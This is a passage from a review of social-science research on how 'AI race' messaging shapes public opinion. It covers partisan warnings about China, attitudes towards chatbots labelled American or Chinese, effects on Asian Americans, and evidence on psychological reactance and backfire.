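A laboratory game provides some support for the idea that people take more risks when they fear losing a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 people into two-player races to develop AI. Each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20%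 chance of being the last.

Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback, which mattered only if that player won or tied. The risk grew in proportion to how often the player chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60% version would face a 30% risk at the end.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that people who generally avoid risk would choose Unsafe less often. But players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their scores on a separate test of attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

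The finding in the title is exploratory, because the researchers looked for the pattern after their original predictions had failed. The strongest pattern was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high when an opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the player further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that being ahead made that player slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The opponent's last move mattered much more consistently.

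The game also doesn't test a race narrative. Every pair competed under the same rules and only the maximum risk varied, so there was no group without a race for comparison. Players who fell behind had a reason to speed up because they stood to lose the contest, but a voter who hears that China is ahead can't respond that way.

With a small change, the game could test the effect of race language. Researchers could keep the rules and payments the same, but tell half the pairs that they were in a race against a rival and the other half that they were working on similar projects. If the pairs told they were racing chose Unsafe more often, the description alone would have made them less careful. That result would apply more to executives and officials, who do make such choices, than to the public.

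### What a decisive test would need

A better experiment on the public would include a control group that reads nothing about a race, a rival or a lead. Its questions would also need to avoid race language. Researchers could ask whether the government should spend more on military AI, and state the cost, instead of asking whether America should invest "to make sure it doesn't fall behind".

Two other groups would read the same facts about what the United States and China are doing in AI, such as how much they spend and which policies they have announced. One group would read a plain account, and the other would read an article that describes the facts as a race America must win. Comparing these two groups would show the effect of the race language, and comparing the plain-account group with the control group would show the effect of the facts. All the articles should come from the same speaker,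 or the researchers should vary the speaker separately, so that they can tell Musk's influence from that of the argument.

The researchers would also need to measure people's values beforehand, preferably in a separate interview some days earlier. If they asked about military strength just before the article, the questions might make people more hawkish. They should decide in advance which groups to compare, because among dozens of possible comparisons a few will look interesting by chance.

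Comparing a message's effects on different groups requires a much larger sample than measuring its average effect. An experiment with one message and one control group needs about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 6 percentage points. It needs about 8,700 to have the same chance of detecting a 6-point difference between the effects on hawks and doves, even if the two groups are equal in size. With three groups of readers, the total rises to about 13,000.

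A survey of that size is possible, since Lundgren and Tallberg ran a slightly larger one, though they divided it among seven countries. They could also ask each person to make several choices, but in a test of articles each person can serve in only one group, because reading an article about the race can't be undone.

Most Americans have already heard of an AI race, so an experiment in the United States would mostly measure the effect of hearing the message once more. An experiment in countries where politicians rarely describe AI as a race would come closer to measuring the effect of hearing it for the first time. Researchers could also interview participants again a few weeks later, because a change of opinion that disappears by then would matter little to a campaign unless people keep hearing the message.

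## Experiments on national and party identity

An *identity-based response* to a message depends on which group a person belongs to and which group the message or its source represents. Such responses may affect whether a message about the AI race persuades someone. For example, a Democrat who agrees that China is a serious rival might still reject a warning about China because Donald Trump's name is attached to it.

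Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, holds that people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they tend to favour those groups over others. Tajfel found this favouritism even when the groups meant almost nothing. Schoolboys who believed that an experimenter had sorted them by their taste in paintings gave more money to boys in their own group.

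People belong to several groups, and which one matters most to them can change. A message about the AI race could therefore have opposite effects. It might remind Democrats and Republicans that they are all Americans facing a foreign rival, which would bring them closer together. Or, if a party leader delivers it, it might remind them of their party and push them further apart. The best tests of these two possibilities used general warnings about China that didn't mention AI.

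### Warnings about China from Trump and Biden

*Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick, 2021) describes a 2019 experiment, run while Trump was president, in which Americans read a short summary of the US intelligence agencies' assessment of the threat from China. Some read that it came from the Trump administration and others that it came from nonpartisan experts. Reading about the threat did not make Democrats and Republicans dislike each other less, and their views on foreign policy showed signs of moving further apart when the warning was attributed to the Trump administration. Myrick concluded that the effect of a foreign threat depends on the domestic politics of the time.

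Yeung and Xu (2025), in *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, repeated the experiment in September 2023 and added Joe Biden, who was then president. They analysed answers from 3,335 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A control group read nothing. The other three groups read that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the end of the Cold War. Each group saw this claim attributed to a different source, which was the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. The rest of the text was identical and said that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidising its own firms, and had become the top threat to American technological competitiveness. These three groups then wrote what they thought of the report.

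Participants rated four policies on a five-point scale: spending more on the military, restricting scientific exchange with China, trading less with China, and giving financial support to American companies in strategic industries. There were 24 treatment effects, one for each combination of the four policies, three messengers and two parties, and all 24 estimates were positive. They were positive even for Democrats who read Trump's warning and Republicans who read Biden's, which suggests that people did not simply reject whatever the other party's leader said.

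The two parties moved in parallel, so the gap between them did not narrow. For example, if a warning raised support for more military spending from 40% to 46% among Democrats and from 60% to 66% among Republicans, both parties would be more hawkish but still 20 points apart.

Yeung and Xu also measured dislike of the other party in four ways, including how warmly people felt towards it and whether they trusted it to do what is right for the country. Dislike did not fall significantly on any of the four measures. This is evidence against the idea that a foreign rival makes people think of themselves as Americans first, because a stronger shared identity should have reduced this dislike.

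Reading the warning also did not make people significantly more likely to see China as a threat. Many probably already did, and the warning may have worked mainly by reminding them of it just before the policy questions. Such an effect could fade quickly.

The experiment can't rule out small differences between the parties. When Yeung and Xu compared a warning's effects on Democrats and Republicans, the margin of error was nearly a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Trump's warning may have raised support for military spending by 0.20 points more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was that Biden's warning raised support for restricting scientific exchange by 0.24 points more among Democrats than among Republicans. Democrats had been less supportive to begin with, so the parties ended up closer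 together. With twelve such comparisons, though, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

### Why the two experiments differ

Both experiments found that a threat from China didn't reduce dislike between the parties. Yeung and Xu's evidence for this is stronger because they used four measures, only one of which Myrick used. The experiments' findings on policy differ, and Yeung and Xu think this is because the two parties had come to agree about China by 2023. In both parties, people in their control group saw China as more of a threat than people in Myrick's control group had in 2019. People have little reason to care who delivers a warning that nearly everyone already believes. One strong Democrat, who distrusted Trump's administration, still wrote of the Trump version, "I do find this report credible."

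Yeung and Xu had also expected Biden to be especially persuasive, because Democratic leaders are seen as less hawkish, which makes a warning from one of them more surprising. That can't be the main explanation, since Trump's warning also moved both parties. There may also be less of a conflict to explain. Yeung and Xu call Myrick's evidence on policy suggestive, and a later researcher, Afiq bin Oslan, reads Myrick's experiment as finding no significant effect on polarisation in either direction.

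*Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) tested a vivid account of the Chinese threat that used images as well as text. The account alone did not reduce polarisation, but it reduced dislike between the parties when people also learned that Democratic and Republican leaders agreed about the danger. A politician who uses the AI race to attack the other party would remove the agreement that made the message unifying.

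The nationalist message in the 2018 arms race experiment may have had a weak effect because the control group had already read about the race. Yeung and Xu's results support this explanation, since their control group read nothing and their warnings raised support for hawkish policies. The comparison is loose because the two experiments were five years apart and asked about different policies.

For the result to apply to AI in 2026, the parties would also have to agree about AI as they did about China in 2023. They may not, because Republicans care much more than Democrats about leading in AI. The messages in Yeung and Xu's study also came from governments and experts, while many race messages come from company executives, whom people may trust less.

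### When the threat justifies action at home

Governments also use foreign threats to justify restrictions on their own citizens. In *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, bin Oslan (2025) expected people to accept such restrictions more readily when a warning about the threat came from their own political side. In October 2023, YouGov gave 3,281 American adults a warning about conflict with China that mentioned the country's growing military, spying on US citizens and cyberattacks on power grids. The text attributed the warning to a think tank, randomly described as nonpartisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning. Participants then answered six questions on seven-point scales.

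The table shows how much more Republicans supported each restriction than Democrats did. A minus sign means Democrats supported it more. The gaps are calculated from bin Oslan's published estimates.

| Republican support minus Democratic support | Nonpartisan think tank | Democratic-leaning | Republican-leaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back a politician who would ban certain social media platforms | +0.64 | +0.20 | +0.61 |
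| Inspect social media content more often | −0.08 | −0.48 | −0.34 |
| Prosecute Americans who use banned foreign software | +0.28 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Bar people with ties to foreign governments from office | +0.48 | +0.52 | +0.37 |
| Let the president ignore the Supreme Court on national security | −0.26 | −0.41 | −0.71 |
| Limit immigration from unfriendly nations such as China | +1.37 | +1.22 | +1.33 |

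The first row partly fits the prediction. Republicans were about 0.4 points less willing to back a ban when the warning came from a Democratic-leaning think tank than when it came from a nonpartisan one. The Supreme Court row contradicts the prediction, because Republicans were less willing to free the president from the court after a warning from a Republican-leaning think tank.

bin Oslan suggests that any mention of party reminded people who was in power. Biden was president, so Republicans would have been giving more power to a government they opposed. The estimates fit this fairly well for inspecting social media and ignoring the court, where Democrats barely moved and Republicans became less supportive. But bin Oslan thought of this explanation after seeing the results. Only three of the twelve tests of whether the messenger affected the parties differently were significant, and none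 of the three would survive a standard correction for making twelve comparisons.

Everyone in the experiment read a warning about China, so the results can't show whether the warning itself made people more willing to give up liberties. The experiment only compared messengers. A think tank that few people have heard of is a much weaker party signal than a president, and bin Oslan accepts that this may be why the results were mixed.

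If the explanation about power is right, a race message could unite the parties on policies aimed at China and divide them on policies that give the government more power at home. For example, support for chip export controls might rise in both parties, while Democrats might resist a Trump administration plan to override local objections to data centres. No experiment has compared the two kinds of AI policy in this way.

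### When AI itself has a nationality

Race narratives encourage people to see AI systems as belonging to one country or another. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated a chatbot in April 2026. Half read that it was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and half that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Both were the same OpenAI model, instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed. They debated either whether government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid.

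Before the debate, people who thought the chatbot was Chinese trusted its honesty and good intentions less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but were just as confident in its ability. After three rounds of argument, participants had moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. The label made no clear difference to this shift, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a fairly small effect. Nobody debated a person or skipped the debate, so some of the shift might have happened without the chatbot, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the labels.

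Liu and colleagues had also expected the Chinese label to matter most to people high in *collective narcissism*, the belief that one's own group is exceptional and that others fail to appreciate it. These people changed their minds less, but they resisted the "American" chatbot as much as the "Chinese" one.

National identity therefore affected what Americans thought of the chatbot's motives but had little effect on whether its arguments persuaded them. Similarly, many Americans worry about Chinese leadership in AI and still download Chinese apps. The result concerns AI directly, but Liu and colleagues didn't use a race message. A national label may matter more when people have just read that China is trying to defeat America, or when the chatbot argues about China itself.

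Edmund Cheng's *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* argues that the same nationalist feelings can lead people to reject foreign AI and support AI from their own country. Someone who feels that foreigners have treated their country's technology companies unfairly may resent a foreign chatbot and take pride in a domestic one. Cheng treats techno-nationalism as a way of interpreting technology that is triggered by where the technology comes from, rather than as a fixed attitude.

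The research has three parts. The first was an analysis of social media discussions about a domestic hardware company under sanctions, a well-known foreign AI system and a celebrated domestic one. Stories that cast the sanctioned company as a victim carried over into discussions of the foreign AI, while people talked about the domestic AI in terms of breakthroughs and national pride. In the second part, an experiment, messages about a threat to the nation's technology significantly lowered positive feelings towards the foreign AI. In the third, people judged the same AI model after reading that it came from their own country, a rival power or an international open-source community.

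Only an abstract of Cheng's research appears to be public, and it doesn't include the country or the size of the effects. Its descriptions would fit Huawei, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so my guess is that the study was about China. The abstract reports an experimental result for the rejection of foreign AI, but its evidence of support for domestic AI comes from social media, where people who feel strongly are the most likely to post. The threat messages may therefore not help a campaign to win support for domestic AI, even if they turn people against foreign AI.

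### Europeans under pressure from Washington

For Europeans, the foreign power in a story about technological rivalry can be the United States. Heermann and Bien, in *Rally Around the Regulatory Polity?*, ran experiments in Germany, France, Poland, Spain and Sweden in December 2025 and January 2026. In one, they told people about the Trump administration's demands that the European Union abandon its digital regulation, to test whether people rally behind European rules when an outsider attacks them or prefer to trade the rules away in tariff negotiations. In another, they reminded people that Europe depends on American or Chinese technology, then asked them to choose between packages of digital policies.

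Heermann and Bien argue that feeling threatened should make people want more European control over technology, while fear of economic retaliation should make them want less. Both effects are plausible, and they may cancel out on average. These are still predictions, since only a conference abstract appears to be public and it contains no results. The experiments also concern digital policy in general rather than AI.

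In *Who supports digital sovereignty regarding artificial intelligence?*, König and Leidorf-Tidå surveyed people in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden on whether they would support home-grown AI even if it cost more and performed worse. They aimed to test whether nationalism, attachment to Europe, or trust in American and Chinese companies predicts this support. The published abstract gives no results.

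For now, the available figures come from ordinary polling. *Large majority of French, German and Spanish public back tough EU stance* reports a YouGov poll for the campaign group People vs Big Tech, in which 47% of Germans, 42% of French people and 38% of Spaniards thought Europe was too relaxed in enforcing its laws on the power of big technology companies. According to the headline, people hold this view despite the risk to relations with Trump. American pressure may have strengthened their support for the rules, or they may have distrusted large technology companies all along. An American politician's call for the West to win the AI race could attract support or provoke resistance in Europe, depending on whether listeners see themselves as part of the same side.

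### Americans whom the story treats as foreign

Messages that call for national unity against a rival may lead people to associate some of their fellow citizens with that rival. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, Kerry McInerney (2024) argues that the AI arms race narrative has this effect on Chinese Americans and other Asian Americans. McInerney traced themes in American coverage of the arms race, collected in 2022 and 2023, to older fears about Asia.

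The argument begins with the claim that the AI race is a contest between civilisations. An American general said in 2023 that the US military would use AI more ethically because American society is "Judeo-Christian", and a journalist traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius. If the two sides differ in their basic nature, cooperation looks hopeless, and the differences seem to lie in the people as well as their governments.

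McInerney then connects this to the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of being overrun by people from Asia, which leads people to treat anyone of Asian descent as an extension of a foreign power. In 1982, when many Americans blamed Japan for layoffs in the car industry, two men in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death. The US government's China Initiative of 2018–2022 was supposed to catch economic spies, but an MIT Technology Review investigation found that 88% of those charged were of Chinese heritage.

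People still use this language. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) quotes an executive at Palantir, an American software and defence company, telling analysts that "we are at war with China" and in an AI arms race.

McInerney shows that the themes exist and where they come from. But the study is a close reading of selected coverage, so it doesn't measure how common the themes are or how they affect readers. The historical cases also had other causes. The China Initiative was about espionage, and its prosecutors might have behaved the same way without any talk of an AI race.

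Several experiments have tested the next step, whether talk of a Chinese threat changes how Americans see their Asian American neighbours. All of them concern China or American power in general:

- *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* found that stories about a threat from China increased both support for hawkish policies and resentment of Asian Americans, especially among Republicans. This happened even when the stories described a threat to some other country.
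- In an experiment by Robert Ralston, texts about American decline modestly increased hostility towards Asian Americans, although they blamed no country or group.
- Francis-Tan, in *How does the perception of China impact Americans' attitudes towards Asian Americans?*, had people read about China and then rate fictitious job applicants. An article in The Diplomat (2025), which appears to describe the same research, reports a bias against Chinese Americans that was limited in size and scope.

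Ralston's result may matter most for messages about the AI race, since "America is falling behind" is a message about decline. A speaker who avoids blaming anyone could still cause some harm. Francis-Tan's results fit *statistical discrimination*, in which people use someone's group to guess at facts about them, better than they fit dislike. An employer might have nothing against Chinese Americans but assume that a Chinese American applicant is more likely to have ties to Beijing. The applicant loses the job either way, but accurate information might help more when the employer is acting on an assumption than when the employer dislikes the group.

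Small changes in wording may also affect readers' attitudes. *Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington's tougher approach* (Collitt, Jao and Tsai, 2026) describes a June 2025 survey in which more than 2,000 adults read a made-up news article about intellectual property theft. After reading a version that blamed "the Chinese government", 28% had a very favourable view of Chinese immigrants, compared with 14% after reading one that blamed "China". In the first group, 21% thought people of Chinese descent were much more loyal to the United States than to China, compared with 11% in the second.

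These effects are surprisingly large for such a small change in wording. Collitt and colleagues report only the most positive answers, and the differences might be smaller across the whole scale. Their organisation, the Committee of 100, represents prominent Chinese Americans and has an interest in the result. The study also had no group that read nothing, so it is unclear whether "China" made people more hostile or "the Chinese government" made them less so. Still, race messages about AI nearly always use "China", and speakers would lose nothing by switching to "the Chinese government".

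### How Chinese and Asian Americans respond

Much less is known about how these messages affect Asian Americans. *State of Chinese Americans Survey 2024* (Chan, Leung and Collitt, 2024) surveyed 504 Chinese American adults before that year's presidential election. It found that 81% were at least a little concerned about the way the candidates talked about China, and 61% said that the language American news media used about China made strangers treat them worse. These answers are respondents' own perceptions, but the experiments above suggest that those perceptions have some basis.

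Many Asian Americans still see China as a threat. In 2023 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 46% of them considered China's rise a critical threat to the United States, compared with 58% of all Americans. They were also less likely than other Americans to say that U.S. leaders paid too little attention to competition with China (36%, compared with about half). Large majorities of Chinese Americans told Chan and colleagues that China poses serious problems for the United States, and many of them must also have worried about the rhetoric. Such a person might agree with a race message but feel less welcome after hearing it, and a question about AI policy would measure only the agreement.

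No published experiment appears to have tested an "AI race" message on Asian Americans. General surveys include too few of them to do so. Asian Americans make up about 7% of the US population and Chinese Americans about a quarter of those, so a typical sample of 2,000 would include roughly 150 Asian Americans and 35 Chinese Americans. A specialist panel like the one Chan and colleagues used would help, but an experiment that divided all 504 participants between one message and a control group could reliably detect only effects of about 12 percentage points or more.

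## Reactance and other reasons a message can backfire

People may resist a race message because they resent the pressure to agree, whichever side the speaker is on. *Psychological reactance* is the anger and counter-arguing that arise when a message seems to threaten a person's freedom to choose. Campaigners worry that reactance will make a message *backfire*, leaving its audience further from its position than if they had not heard it. No published experiment appears to have measured reactance to race messages about AI. Most of the evidence comes from health campaigns, with some newer work on political outreach and social policy.

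### Brehm's theory in four steps

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, describe four steps:

1. A person believes they have a freedom, which can be a freedom to do something or to hold an opinion. They have to know that the option exists and feel able to take it.
2. Something threatens or removes the freedom. A ban removes it, while an attempt at persuasion only threatens it. Even a favour can be a threat, because people feel pressure to return it.
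3. The person wants the freedom back. This motive is reactance, and it tends to be stronger when the threat is more severe or the speaker is more obviously trying to persuade.
4. The person tries to restore the freedom. They may do the forbidden thing, encourage others to do it, or turn on whoever made the threat. The forbidden option also tends to become more attractive.

For example, when the legal drinking age in the United States rose from 18 to 21, newly underage college students drank more.

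Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so early researchers inferred it from what people did next. In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen compared four models of reactance and found the most support for the one that treats it as a combination of anger and negative thoughts. Researchers who use this model ask people how angry a message made them. To measure negative thoughts, they either have people rate their own or have coders classify the thoughts people wrote down.

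Researchers also ask people whether the message seemed to threaten their freedom, because in reactance theory that perception comes before reactance. Without that question, they could mistake other reactions for reactance, since insults and poor arguments also produce anger and negative thoughts.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies that used measures of this kind. Forceful language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts. Persuasion had a correlation of −0.23 with anger and −0.18 with negative thoughts. These correlations are modest. Multiplying 0.21 by −0.23 gives about −0.05, so even if anger caused all of the resistance associated with it, forceful language would reduce persuasion only slightly by making people angry.

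*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, and also found broad support for the theory. But the results varied widely between studies, partly depending on the participants' age and sex.

Describing an outcome as a gain or a loss made no clear difference to reactance, though only a few studies compared the two. If the same is true of AI race messages, "America must win" and "America must not lose" should provoke about equal resistance, because both use "must".

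### Which freedom a race message threatens

A poster telling people to stop drinking threatens their own freedom to drink. An AI race message usually tells people what their country must do, so the threat is less personal. It could still threaten their freedom to make up their own minds, or their freedom as citizens to refuse a technology or slow it down, which a politician denies by saying "we have no choice."

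Some people never believed that voters had a say over AI. According to Brehm's theory, they have no such freedom to lose, so the same words shouldn't provoke them. Others may have tried to resist, failed and given up. Psychologists call this learned helplessness, and in a poll it could look like indifference or even agreement.

People may also resist a restriction more when it still seems avoidable. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 undergraduates that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some students then read that the government would definitely lower the limits. Others read that the change depended on a vote by officials, which would probably pass. Compared with students who read nothing about the government's plans, the first group viewed lower limits more favourably and the second less favourably. Both effects came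 mainly from students who drove often.

A second experiment tested how 258 Americans reacted to a ban on using a phone while driving. They said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them when the ban was certain, but more when it had even a small chance of failing. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

By analogy, people might come to accept the AI race if they hear that it has begun and nobody can stop it, but might resist if they hear that America must not slow down while developers are publicly discussing a slowdown. President Trump's reply to Dario Amodei in September 2026 fits the second case. The analogy is loose because Laurin and colleagues studied driving rules that would affect participants directly. Also, in the student experiment, the increase in opposition fell just short of statistical significance.

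Fear could reduce reactance. In an experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, controlling messages aroused the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who had felt uncertain, a controlling message aroused no more reactance than a supportive one. Many race messages begin with a warning about China, followed by a demand for American action. The warning might unsettle people enough that they resist the demand less, but no one has tested this.

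Repeating a message could also increase or reduce reactance. In one theory, a person who is still angry about one demand becomes more sensitive to the next. But in some experiments, people vented their reactance on an earlier message and then resisted a later one less. A voter who sees several advertisements about the AI race in an evening might respond either way.

### One message in two versions

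Politicians and executives often use the controlling language that reactance researchers study. Pew Research Center quotes Trump as saying that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and Alexandr Wang's newspaper advertisement also used "must". The table shows an invented race message, rewritten to leave the reader more choice.

| Forceful version | Choice-respecting version | What changes |
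| --- | --- | --- |
| America must win the AI race. | America could try to stay ahead in AI. | "Could" replaces "must" |
| China is racing to overtake us, so we have no choice. | China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and we could respond in several ways. | The reader has options |
| We can't slow down. | Slowing down might make AI safer, but it might also let China take the lead. | Slowing down has benefits as well as risks |
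| Only a fool would let China win. | Thoughtful people disagree about how much winning matters. | The insult is gone |
| Congress must pass this bill now. | If you agree, you could ask your representative to support this bill. The choice is yours. | The reader decides |

The first line is the only one that changes little besides the tone. The second and third lines change the argument, because the gentler version contradicts the claim that "we have no choice." A speaker who believes that claim couldn't honestly use the gentler version. The fourth line removes an insult, which would have angered people even if it didn't threaten their freedom. If the gentler message did better overall, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

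Health research supports some of these changes. Advice on preventing skin cancer provoked less reactance when it offered two options, sunscreen or protective clothing, instead of one. Reminding people at the end of a health appeal that the choice was theirs made it less threatening. But Rosenberg and colleagues warn that such reminders can have no effect or even backfire after a message that is already gentle. "The choice is yours" might therefore help more at the end of the forceful version.

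Gentler wording doesn't always persuade more people. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception*, Czarnek and Kossowska (2024) told Polish adults that medical scientists agreed COVID-19 vaccines were safe. In one version, they also acknowledged that public opinion was divided, to reduce reactance. Both versions made people more aware that scientists agreed, but neither clearly changed attitudes to vaccination.

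Nobody appears to have tested a pair of race messages like the one in the table. GovAI's 2018 experiment didn't measure whether its messages angered people or seemed to threaten their freedom. Oh, Nah and Yang, in *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, surveyed 297 people about reactance to the AI applications they use, rather than to messages about AI. Futures Garden's *Reactance and future narratives*, a page on a personal notes site, reports finding no academic work by early 2026 that applied reactance theory to messages about the future. It also reports that nobody had tested whether "this future will come" provokes more reactance than "this future could come".

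### When people know that a campaign wants to persuade them

The best recent evidence on reactance in politics comes from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. In February and March 2026, they surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each person named a political or social issue they cared about, then read about an opposing campaign that wanted to contact people like them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade, and whether participants would talk to a human or an AI chatbot.

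The table shows how these changes affected average answers on seven-point scales. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| Opinion of the contact | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | Chatbot instead of human (US / UK) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It threatens my freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| It is acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| I would avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
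| I think worse of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| I would take part | −0.18* / −0.23 | +0.02* / −0.03* |

Openly trying to persuade people raised their sense of threat in the United States from about 3.2 to 4.0, the midpoint of the scale. This is a large change for a few words, especially since nobody had yet heard an argument. Using a chatbot made the contact about as unacceptable as open persuasion did, but raised the sense of threat much less. People also agreed more strongly that the contact was "not how campaigns should operate" when it involved a chatbot than when it involved persuasion. They seem to have objected to the chatbot mainly because they found it improper, and to persuasion mainly because they felt pressured.

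Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected people to dislike persuasion by a chatbot more than the sum of the separate effects of persuasion and chatbots would predict. They found no sign of this in either country. In the United Kingdom, several of the combined effects were smaller than that sum.

The threat people felt also had little effect on whether they would take part. The researchers measured the perceived threat but not the anger and negative thoughts that define reactance in Dillard and Shen's model, and they didn't test whether anyone changed their mind. They also chose conditions in which reactance should be strong, since participants picked issues they cared about and the campaign always opposed their views. Many Americans think leading in AI is only somewhat important, so they may feel less threatened by a message about the AI race.

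If the result carries over, an advertisement like Wang's may start at a disadvantage compared with a news report with the same facts, because people know that an advertisement is meant to persuade them.

### When one added emphasis makes people angry

Even a message with a popular aim can anger part of its audience if it stresses something they dislike. In *Testing message strategies that minimize White Americans' backlash to racial equity information*, Wicke, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 871 White Americans one of two messages about a redistributive policy. One explained how the policy would benefit everyone, and the other added that it would especially benefit minority racial groups. People who read the second message felt more anger, endorsed more harmful stereotypes about other racial groups, and saw the government as less responsible for dealing with poverty.

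Wicke and colleagues also used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a message's effect passes through an intermediate step such as anger. It suggested that these reactions reduced support for the policy. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could randomly choose who read which message, but not who became angry. People who already disliked redistribution may have been more likely both to become angry and to oppose the policy.

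The experiment also compared two messages with each other, so it can't show whether either backfired compared with no message. A team that included some of the same researchers ran a better test. In *Centering historically minoritized populations to design effective messages about an evidence-based policy*, Niederdeppe, Porticella and colleagues (2025) tested messages in favour of a larger child tax credit on 4,483 Black, Hispanic and White adults. Their control group read a plain description of the policy.

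Among White participants, support averaged 3.78 on the researchers' scale in the control group, 3.92 after a message about benefits to all children, and 3.84 after a message that also mentioned the larger benefits to Black and Hispanic children. The rise to 3.84 could easily be due to chance, but the researchers could rule out anything more than a very small fall. Support didn't fall among Republicans either. Black and Hispanic participants became more supportive after both messages.

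The two studies are compatible if the added emphasis angered some White readers without turning them against the policy. Niederdeppe and colleagues report no measure of anger, so this is only a plausible explanation. Messages about an AI race with China also add a contested emphasis, since a speaker could argue for public spending on AI without mentioning China. If mentioning China angered some listeners, that alone would not show that the speaker had lost their support.

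### Three things that look like reactance

Ordinary disagreement also produces anger and counter-arguments. Stephanie Stewart, the science teacher who rejected the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it", may have resented being told that America had no choice, or she may have thought it a bad argument. Gentler wording would make a difference only in the first case. Someone who cares more about workers' jobs than about beating China will probably still do so however politely a politician argues for the race.

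A message may also backfire because people distrust the speaker, and party loyalty can contribute to that distrust. Experiments that change only the speaker, like those with warnings from Trump and Biden, can test for this. Researchers should measure trust before people read the message, because reactance can also cause distrust. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people thought worse of an organisation once they knew it wanted to persuade them.

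People may also move away from a message because they heard a good argument against it. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a survey that seems to show this. The group asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, then showed them an argument that AI is dangerous and asked again. In the first round, each argument came with a list of counter-arguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change theirs.

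This confused the researchers, because many of those who lowered their estimates said they found the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counter-arguments, estimates rose overall. In the main round of about 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

If people had been equally likely to move up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen only about once in 80 tries. But the researchers compared separate rounds of what AI Impacts calls a "small and scrappy" poll, and didn't randomly decide who saw the counter-arguments. In the main round, people rated a decoy argument about AI's contribution to music production among the most compelling, so the ratings may not mean much.

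An argument based on expert opinion was the least effective at raising participants' risk estimates, and a reader who commented on the survey suggested a good explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of an expert's risk estimate, while participants' average estimate was 24%. Participants who moved towards the experts' view would therefore have lowered their estimates, even though the argument was meant to alarm them.

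The same could happen with a race message. Many Americans told Pew Research Center that China was already ahead in AI. A warning that China might catch up by 2030 could reassure them, because it implies that America is still ahead. They might become less willing to hurry, even though they felt no threat to their freedom.

Counter-arguments matter outside surveys too, because people often hear both sides. A news report about Trump's case for racing may also quote a scientist who thinks racing is dangerous. If readers then become less keen on the race, it may be because they found the scientist more convincing, not because Trump's words backfired.

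### How rare backfire is

The idea that facts often backfire spread after a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016) reports that conservatives in that study who were told Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants, including the polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely, and none backfired. In an interview with Poynter (2016), they said that people across the political spectrum generally moved at least part of the way towards the facts, especially when a correction contradicted the other side.

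Wood and Porter studied factual corrections, whereas a race message also asks people to support a policy. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) comes closer to that case. In three survey experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, Guess and Coppock gave people information that went against their opinions. They found no evidence of backlash, even under conditions where theory predicted it. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* later listed eight corrections to the study, none of which changed this conclusion.

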